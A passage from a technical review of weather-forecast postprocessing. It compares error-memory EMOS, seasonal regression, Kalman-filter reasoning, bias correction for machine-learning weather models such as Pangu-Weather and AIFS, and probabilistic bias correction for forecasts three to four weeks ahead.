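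The gain from memory was small but widespread. At 99% of the stations, at least one of the three memory versions improved on seasonal EMOS, and at 91% the standardised version did best. The largest improvements, up to 5%, were mostly in the mountains. The standardised version had a significantly lower CRPS than seasonal EMOS in more than half of all combinations of station and lead time, and the other two versions did in about a quarter.

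Adding an equation for changing variance did not improve the forecasts. It reduced the share of station and lead-time combinations with significantly autocorrelated squared errors from about 80% to about 17%, but the CRPS stayed the same and the intervals became slightly too narrow. With five years of daily data, a test can detect dependence that is too weak to matter for the forecasts.

Long records also affect how many past errors the models use. In the new models, the selection procedure most often chose two. Möller and Gross's procedure, fitted each day to 90 days of data at Frankfurt over ten years, chose none on 36% of days and one on 40%. The criterion adds a first past error only if the estimated correlation exceeds about 0.15 with 90 days of data, or about 0.03 with five years.

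Remembering past errors lowered the mean squared error by 1.5%, and standardising the errors first nearly tripled that reduction, to 4.1%. But if the forecast standard deviation varies independently from day to day by 40% around its average, standardising should increase the reduction by only about a third.

Another part of the equations may explain some of the difference. The standardised errors also have a mean, $\eta$, which the model multiplies by the day's standard deviation, so the correction can be larger on uncertain days. If forecasts tend to be too warm on days with a large spread, this term corrects them without using the latest errors. Its benefit need not fade with lead time, so it is probably no larger than the whole gain over seasonal EMOS at five days, which was only about 1%.

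### Why memory loses its value at longer lead times

Standardised memory reduced the CRPS by 4% at a lead time of one day, 3% at two days, 2% at three and 1% at four and five. The reduction shrinks with lead time mainly because of the delay in verification. When a five-day forecast starts, the errors for the four days before its target day are still unknown.

The model can fill such a gap with its own predictions, which is the same as multiplying the last known error by $\tau^h$. With $\tau = 0.3$, almost nothing remains of that error after three days. Jobst and colleagues likewise attribute the fade to the growing number of errors the model has to predict.

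However, a single coefficient of 0.3 would make the benefit fade much faster than it did. The slower fade is easier to explain if each error has two parts, a persistent one $u_t$ and daily noise $v_t$:

$$r_t = u_t + v_t, \qquad u_t = \tau u_{t-1} + w_t .$$

This model needs a Kalman filter because an observation no longer determines the state exactly. Suppose the persistent part accounts for 30% of the error variance and shrinks by 20% a day, so about half is left after three days. The gain then settles at 0.23. The table compares the expected reductions in RMSE with the CRPS reductions in the test. For normal distributions of the right width, RMSE and CRPS fall by the same percentage.

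| Lead time | One coefficient of 0.3 | Persistent part plus noise | Test in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 2 days | 0.4% | 2.9% | 3% |
| 3 days | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2% |
| 4 days | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1% |
| 5 days | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1% |

The close match does not prove that the errors have this structure, because other values would fit about as well and the calculation assumes the same structure at every lead time. But the structure is consistent with the choice of two past errors in most fits. If only the last two errors are available, the best weights in this example are 0.21 and 0.14. The second error helps because averaging two errors reduces the noise.

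Unlike the lead-time filter in the Danish trial, a model that remembers daily errors starts with one that is already 24 hours old, so a 4% gain on the first day is respectable.

Two details may have limited the memory versions' performance at longer lead times. First, the article describes filling gaps in two ways, with the autoregressive predictions and with a weighted average of nearby observed temperatures. The average would work poorly, because subtracting the forecast from it mixes the forecast error with the change in the weather. Second, the published fitting steps appear to use yesterday's error at every lead time. The fitted distributions would then be too narrow for forecasts that cannot use that error, by up to 5% with a coefficient of 0.3. This would be consistent with the memory versions' slightly lower coverage.

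### What the seasonal gain contains

The 10% gain is the combined effect of adding a seasonal cycle and lengthening the archive, since EMOS used only 30 days of data and seasonal EMOS used five years. Fitting a regression without a seasonal cycle to all five years would have separated the two effects, but Jobst and colleagues did not do this.

A rough calculation suggests that the archive could account for much of the difference. Estimating an intercept and a slope from $n$ independent days increases the mean squared error by about $2/n$. Because errors on neighbouring days are similar, 30 days may be equivalent to only 15 to 20 independent ones. That alone would raise the RMSE by 5 to 6%, and the RMSE of EMOS was 8.7% above that of seasonal EMOS. A 30-day window also lags behind the season, which would add to the difference, especially at five days.

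Lang and colleagues found a smaller gain from past seasons, 3 to 5%, but they compared against a 40-day window rather than a 30-day one and tested forecasts only up to three days ahead. The 30-day window in the German test also produced intervals that were much too narrow. A longer window, or a forecast distribution that included the uncertainty of the coefficients, would have been a stronger baseline.

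The test includes neither a Kalman filter with a seasonal term nor a seasonal regression followed by a decaying average. Either would show whether a state that returns to zero is better than one that drifts, though the answer may depend on the year. The best memory model did well in 2020 with its coefficients unchanged from 2015–2019, but a single year gives little evidence of how well it handles a lasting change in the bias. The data also contain no night-time forecasts, whose bias often depends strongly on the weather.

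### AR-EMOS in a European benchmark

AR-EMOS did better in a comparison where the other methods had no advantage in training data. In *The EUPPBench postprocessing benchmark dataset v1.0*, Demaeyer, Bhend and colleagues (2023) compared eight methods for correcting ECMWF temperature forecasts in western and central Europe, up to five days ahead. Baran and Mihalina's neural networks used data from the same collection. The team trained all eight methods on reforecasts covering 20 past years and tested them on the daily forecasts of 2017 and 2018. Forecast temperature was the only predictor apart from the date and fixed information such as station height.

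The version of EMOS in this benchmark already had seasonal terms, again sine and cosine waves with one and two cycles a year. Most methods performed similarly. A neural network that learned from all stations and lead times together had the lowest CRPS, and its advantage was clearest at stations above 1,000 m. In pairwise significance tests by Demaeyer and colleagues, that network, seasonal EMOS, AR-EMOS and one other method ranked ahead of the rest. AR-EMOS also seemed to have the smallest biases overall.

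This was a hard test for error memory because the reforecasts used for fitting started three or four days apart, while the test forecasts came every day. According to the code notes in EUPP-benchmark's *Postprocessing with Autoregressive Heteroscedastic EMOS (AR-EMOS)*, a moving window made no sense with such data, so Möller fitted the model once for each station and lead time. The model therefore estimated how errors three or four days apart are related and applied this to errors one day apart. In the example with a persistent part and noise, the correlation is 0.24 after one day but only about 0.14 after three and a half, so the fitted memory would be too weak.

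Another handicap was that the reforecasts had 11 members and the forecasts 51, so Möller could not fit a separate model to each member. She fitted one model to the control run and one to the mean of the other reforecast members, then applied the second to every forecast member except the control. The benchmark also replaced missing predictions with the raw forecast, which left AR-EMOS with large biases in those cases.

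AR-EMOS still performed nearly as well as a seasonal regression, even without a seasonal term. It uses the past errors of uncorrected forecasts, which contain the seasonal bias, so it can correct part of that bias. In the German test, its CRPS was 4% higher than that of seasonal EMOS, with 90 days of errors to learn from instead of five years. The smaller gap in the benchmark is consistent with the calculation above, in which much of the apparent seasonal gain comes from the longer archive.

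## Bias correction for machine-learning weather models

A machine-learning weather model replaces the equations of atmospheric physics with a neural network trained on past weather. The network takes maps of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at one moment and calculates the same maps for a few hours later. Each output becomes the input for the next step until the forecast reaches the desired lead time. *Online bias correction in data-driven weather forecast models* (Knopf, 2025) studies Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The model has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 56-hour forecast consists of two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps.

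The weights of such a network stay fixed until someone retrains it, but its bias can still change because the error depends on the weather. A network that handles low cloud badly has a larger bias in the months when low cloud is common. A warming climate may have a similar, slower effect by making conditions that were rare in the training years more frequent. Upgrades to a centre's physics-based model may also change the bias, because they can change the analyses from which daily forecasts usually start. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a new model trained first on ERA5 and then on a mixture of ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses. The effects of climate and of new analyses are plausible, but Knopf measured only the seasonal effect.

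Forecasting centres also upgrade their machine-learning models. ECMWF replaced the first version of its machine-learning ensemble on 12 May 2026, the same day it upgraded the IFS, so users had to deal with two possible shifts in bias at once.

### A cold bias that builds up

Knopf compared Pangu-Weather's 850 hPa temperature forecasts with ERA5. On global average, the forecasts were slightly too cold after one day, and this bias grew almost linearly over ten days. The biases of ECMWF's physics-based model and of NeuralGCM, which combines a physical core with learned components, were generally smaller and steadier.

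Regional biases were larger, reaching about 0.2 °C in either direction after one day and 0.4 °C after three, and ranging from −1 to +0.7 °C after ten. By then the forecasts were too cold over much of the southern middle latitudes and the northern oceans, and too warm over East Asia and parts of Canada. Some of the warm bias means little, because the 850 hPa level lies below the ground in places such as the Himalayas, where ERA5 can only fill in a value.

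The broad pattern was similar all year, but its strength changed with the season. Over the south-east Pacific, the cold bias in one-day forecasts was much stronger from June to August than from December to February. Knopf suspects that the model poorly reproduces the effects of the low cloud common there.

A simple formula shows how small errors build up. Let each 24-hour step add a bias $\delta$ and pass on a fraction $\varphi$ of the bias already present. After $h$ steps the bias is

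$$b_h = \delta\left(1 + \varphi + \dots + \varphi^{h-1}\right).$$

If $\varphi$ is 1, the bias grows linearly, as Pangu-Weather's roughly did. Its global mean bias in 2022 was −0.028 °C after one day, which would grow to −0.28 °C after ten steps and −0.84 °C after thirty. If $\varphi$ were 0.8, the bias would level off at five times $\delta$.

### Correcting the result or every step

All the corrections in the earlier sections change only the finished forecast. The alternative, often called online correction, adjusts the output of each model step before it becomes the input for the next. This could stop the bias from building up and keep the simulated weather more realistic. Knopf cites earlier work on a physics-based model in which a learned correction of this kind extended useful forecasts of the 500 hPa height by about a day.

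A forecaster who corrects a finished ten-day forecast needs the errors of past ten-day forecasts, while one who corrects each step needs only the errors of one-day forecasts, which are known after a day. However, the second step starts from a forecast rather than an analysis, so its bias may differ from the bias the correction has learned.

Knopf first corrected finished 24-hour forecasts, with a separate correction for each point on a coarse 64-by-32 grid. The training data covered 2018–2021, after Pangu-Weather's own training period, and 2022 was the test year. A linear regression on the forecast temperature, the north–south wind and the time of year reduced the global mean bias by 61%, from −0.028 to −0.011 °C, but made the bias worse in many regions. The global mean is a poor measure of a local correction because warm and cold errors cancel.

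Knopf also tried six versions of XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. These versions reduced the global mean bias by 56 to 66% and reduced some of the strongest regional biases. The largest reduction came from a version with temperature as its only predictor. Adding wind, humidity and the day of the year brought no clear benefit.

For the online test, Knopf applied one of the XGBoost corrections after every 24-hour step of two 30-day forecasts, each with ten members. This correction had left a bias of −0.012 °C after one day, so if the formula above held with $\varphi = 1$, the correction would have reduced the bias after 30 days from −0.84 to −0.37 °C.

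The results were much less regular. The correction reduced the global bias on the first day of both forecasts. In the forecast from 15 December 2022, it then made the bias more negative on most days up to day 24 and clearly reduced it only after day 25. In the forecast from 2 February 2023, it helped between days 12 and 19 and made the bias more negative at most other times. The corrected forecasts also became too warm over the Himalayas.

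Two forecasts are far too few to measure a bias several weeks ahead, when most of the error comes from unpredictable weather. The correction also changed only one of the 69 fields that Pangu-Weather passes from step to step, so the corrected temperatures no longer matched the pressure levels above and below. Knopf recommends testing over a full year and developing corrections that adapt to changing conditions.

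The training data may also have a problem. The scales on the maps of mean squared error reach 50 °C² and more, equivalent to errors of about 7 °C, which is implausibly large for a leading model one day ahead. In the linear regression, the estimated bias rises with the forecast temperature everywhere, most strongly in the stormy southern latitudes, although a nearly correct forecast should give a coefficient close to zero. In the northern middle latitudes, the bias peaks around May and is lowest around October, roughly when temperatures rise and fall fastest.

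All three patterns would appear if the data paired each forecast with the ERA5 temperature of the day before. Such a mismatch would hardly affect a yearly mean, but it would make the correction pull unusual temperatures towards normal. With a coefficient of 0.3, the correction would lower a forecast 10 °C above normal by 3 °C, and an online correction would repeat this pull at every step. This explanation is a guess, but it is another reason not to conclude from the two cases that online correction fails in general.

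### Wind forecasts with and without physics

Kocsis and Baran compared wind-speed forecasts from the IFS and ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble, AIFS, using 50 members of each and lead times of 1 to 15 days. The data ran from July to November 2025, and the test covered the last 79 days.

Kocsis and Baran corrected each ensemble with EMOS and with quantile regression, fitting both to their 60-day windows. With EMOS, a few extremely windy days at a station could produce absurd coefficients, so they added a penalty on very large values to the fit. Quantile regression estimates 50 points of the forecast distribution separately, without assuming a shape for it. It has many more coefficients than EMOS, so each day they sorted the stations into 100 groups with similar winds and forecast errors and pooled the data within each group.

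Before correction, AIFS had a CRPS about 4% higher and a mean absolute error about 3% higher than the IFS. The differences were significant at every lead time. Both ensembles had a worse CRPS than a simple climatology made from each station's latest 50 observations.

Correction removed most of the gap. With EMOS, the IFS remained significantly better for the first four days and on day 15. AIFS was slightly better from day 5 to day 12, but the difference was not significant. Quantile regression left the IFS with a somewhat larger advantage than EMOS did. Either method made both ensembles significantly better than climatology up to day 11.

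The gap probably narrows because much of it comes from differences between the model grid and the station. AIFS has a grid spacing of about 30 km, against 9 km for the IFS, so it smooths out more local terrain. Suppose two models have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, and their biases vary between stations with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 m/s. Their RMSEs are 1.80 and 1.92 m/s, a difference of 7%. Correcting the bias at each station reduces both to 1.50 m/s. In Müller's trial in the Alps, MOS likewise removed nearly all the difference between temperature forecasts on a fine and a coarse grid.

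EMOS had a lower CRPS than quantile regression in the first week of the forecast, but the difference was significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression had better coverage at all lead times and did better for strong winds at longer lead times. The test covered only autumn in the northern hemisphere and spring in the southern, and it used model versions that ECMWF replaced in May 2026. Because AIFS had been operational for only five months, the test did not include a longer or static training period for comparison.

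### Probabilistic Bias Correction for weeks three and four

Forecasts made more than two weeks ahead can estimate the odds for a whole week's weather, but not predict the weather on a particular day. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) developed Probabilistic Bias Correction (PBC) for such forecasts in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. PBC extends the same research group's earlier method, which Microsoft calls Adaptive Bias Correction, from single values to probabilities.

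The forecasts are for weekly temperature, rainfall and sea level pressure on a global grid, for days 19 to 25 (week 3) and days 26 to 32 (week 4). Five bins divide the range of each variable at each grid point, so that each would contain a fifth of the weeks in the past 20 years. Let $F_k$ be the forecast probability that the value falls in one of the lowest $k$ bins, and let $O_k$ be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The ranked probability score (RPS) and the skill score (RPSS) are

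$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k - O_k)^2, \qquad \text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{average RPS of the forecast}}{\text{average RPS of climatology}} .$$

Climatology gives each of the five bins a probability of 20%, so its ranked probability score (RPS) is 1.20 if the coldest bin occurs. A forecast with probabilities of 30, 22, 18, 16 and 14% from coldest to warmest would score 0.83 if the coldest bin occurred and 1.59 if the warmest did. Over many forecasts, a ranked probability skill score (RPSS) of 0 means no improvement on climatology, and 1 means a perfect score.

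PBC makes two corrections and averages them. The first, Debias++, subtracts the average error of past probabilities at the same place and time of year:

$$\tilde F_k = F_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\left(O_{k,s} - F_{k,s}\right).$$

The $n$ past cases come from the previous 20 years and lie within 14, 28 or 35 days of the target date. PBC uses the range that would have given the best scores over the last three years. If the model has given the coldest bin a 28% chance on average, but that bin occurred only 20% of the time, PBC lowers a new forecast of 30% to 22%.

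The second correction, Persistence++, is a linear regression for each grid point and bin boundary:

$$\tilde F_k = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_k + \beta_2 O_k^{(1)} + \beta_3 O_k^{(2)} + \beta_4 F_k .$$

Here $C_k$ is the climatological probability for the date, and $O_k^{(1)}$ and $O_k^{(2)}$ record the outcomes of two earlier weeks. If $\beta_1 = 0.6$, $\beta_4 = 0.4$ and the other coefficients are zero, a 50% forecast for a bin with a climatological probability of 20% becomes 32%. The regression can pull an overconfident forecast towards climatology and can also use recent weather.

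PBC retrains both corrections every day on the data available by then. Debias++ still adapts slowly to a lasting change, because each of the 20 years counts about equally and a new year makes up only 5% of the total. But the long archive suits this lead time. A forecast for week 4 can be verified only 32 days after it starts, so the errors in a 30-day window would be about 46 days old on average. In the earlier example, where the seasonal bias swings between −2 and +2 °C, a correction based on that window would be off by up to 1.6 °C because of this delay. PBC avoids most of this error by using the same season in past years.

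Guan and colleagues applied PBC to forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the machine-learning model AIFS-SUBS, and PoET, a neural network that corrects the physics-based ensemble. The table gives the RPSS of the reference forecasts and the relative gain from PBC. For ECMWF's ensemble, the reference includes the centre's usual debiasing, which compares each forecast with the model's own reforecasts.

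| Reference forecast | Test period | Variable | RPSS before PBC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased ECMWF ensemble | 2016–2024 | Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% |
| | | Pressure | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% |
| PoET | 2024 | Temperature | 0.16–0.19 | 5–7% |
| | | Pressure | 0.08–0.10 | 15–23% |
| | | Rainfall | 0.03–0.04 | 68–98% |
| AIFS-SUBS | 2025 | Average of all three | 0.03 | About 100% |

ECMWF's debiasing left almost no skill for rainfall, although the raw forecasts had an RPSS of 0.023. PBC roughly tripled that figure.

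The percentages look large because the original skill is so small. Winn (2026) wrote in the MIT News article *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* that the method had doubled the accuracy of a gold-standard model. In the paper, the doubling refers to the average skill of AIFS-SUBS. An increase in RPSS from 0.03 to 0.06 lowers the average RPS, an error score, from 97% to 94% of the climatological value, a drop of about 3%. This is still a useful gain at a range where many forecasts do no better than climatology.

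In the test on AIFS-SUBS, PBC learned from the model's reforecasts for the previous 20 years, but the model had been trained on 15 of those years. The model's errors are probably smaller for weather it was trained on than for new weather, so the reforecasts may have understated the bias to expect in 2025.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from removing bias. For ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, Persistence++ alone was significantly better than the usual debiasing for every variable and lead time except pressure in week 4. Debias++ brought smaller improvements. Guan and colleagues emphasise the value of recent observations, especially for rainfall, but they did not test Persistence++ without them. Some of the advantage of Persistence++ may come from moving forecasts towards climatology, as also happened with the learned weights for electricity demand.

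The strongest evidence comes from ECMWF's real-time forecasting competition, AI Weather Quest, where the PBC entry ranked first against 34 other teams for all three variables and both weeks from September to November 2025. Over that season and the following winter, it was the only entry significantly better than ECMWF's debiased ensemble for every variable and week. The entry combined corrected forecasts from the physics-based ensemble and PoET, so its success is weak evidence of how well the correction works on a purely machine-learning model.

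ECMWF began running AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time in late 2026. The model uses 24-hour steps instead of 6-hour ones, which limits the build-up of errors because each forecast needs fewer steps. According to ECMWF, it matches the skill of the IFS from week 2 to week 6 and has markedly smaller biases. Its forecast maps show differences from the model's own average over 20 years of reforecasts, which removes much of the remaining bias.

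### Where a Kalman filter could fit

None of these corrections is a state-space model, because none has an equation for how the bias changes from one day to the next. Knopf's regressions keep the same coefficients after training, Kocsis and Baran refit theirs to a sliding window, and PBC retrains on a long archive. Persistence++ uses recent data, but its predictors are past weather, not past forecast errors.

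Knopf, Kocsis and Baran, and Guan and colleagues also did not test a Kalman filter or a DLM. Other researchers may have done so, but these studies do not show whether either method would correct machine-learning forecasts better than a sliding window. The filter's equations need only forecasts and observations, so they apply to AIFS in the same way as to the IFS. The May 2026 upgrades would be a good test because both models changed on a known date.

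A filter could also estimate the bias of a single one-day step, so that the forecast can be corrected at each step. It could then use errors only a day old, even for a ten-day forecast. But any mistake in the estimate would build up over the steps, as the bias itself does. Suppose one-day errors at a grid point have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. Thirty independent days then give the step bias with a standard error of 0.15 °C, which grows to about 1.5 °C after ten steps if each step passes the mistake on in full. Suppose also that ten-day errors have a standard deviation of 4 °C and that 30 days of them are worth 10 independent ones. Estimating the ten-day bias directly then gives a standard error of 1.3 °C. In this example, the more recent data bring no advantage while the bias is steady, though they might after an upgrade.
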